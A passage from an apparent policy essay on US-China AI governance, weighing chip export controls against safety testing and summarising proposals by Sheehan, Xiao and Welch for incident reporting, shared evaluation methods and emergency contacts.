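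A technological lead gives developers time for extra safety work only if they are willing to give up some of that lead. If American companies are six months ahead, for example, they could use two months for extra testing and still be four months ahead. Welch reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to slow frontier development so that safety research can catch up, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agree. Trump rejected such calls, writing, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Under that policy, chip controls may slow China down without making American models any safer.

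Sheehan and Xiao disagree most clearly about chips. Sheehan insists that the United States must not loosen its export controls in exchange for Chinese safety promises, because a country that takes precautions only as a concession will not take them seriously. He would walk away if China wanted only looser controls. His reasoning is sound for safety work that requires lasting effort, such as research on keeping control of agents, but less convincing for simple measures that the other side can check, such as a visit to a data centre. Past arms treaties included inspections that governments disliked but accepted as part of a bargain.

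The evidence from 2026 supports Sheehan's view of small steps and the critics' view of larger ones. Incident warnings require little trust, but shared thresholds or a chip inventory would require each government to open companies and data centres to a rival trying to overtake it. New restrictions make such access harder to justify at home.

In July, the Brookings participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on a specific issue, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models or how to report AI risks to the financial system. The second would suit Bessent's Treasury. Welch, writing for the German Marshall Fund two days before the Washington summit, expected little from it but thought that talks could lay the foundation for more serious coordination later.

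The American and Chinese researchers nearly agree on the first practical steps. Sheehan wants the two countries to exchange methods for testing dangerous capabilities, and Xiao wants a joint technical group on evaluation and incident reporting. Xiao would begin by having both countries name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, which would not require either to relax any chip restrictions.
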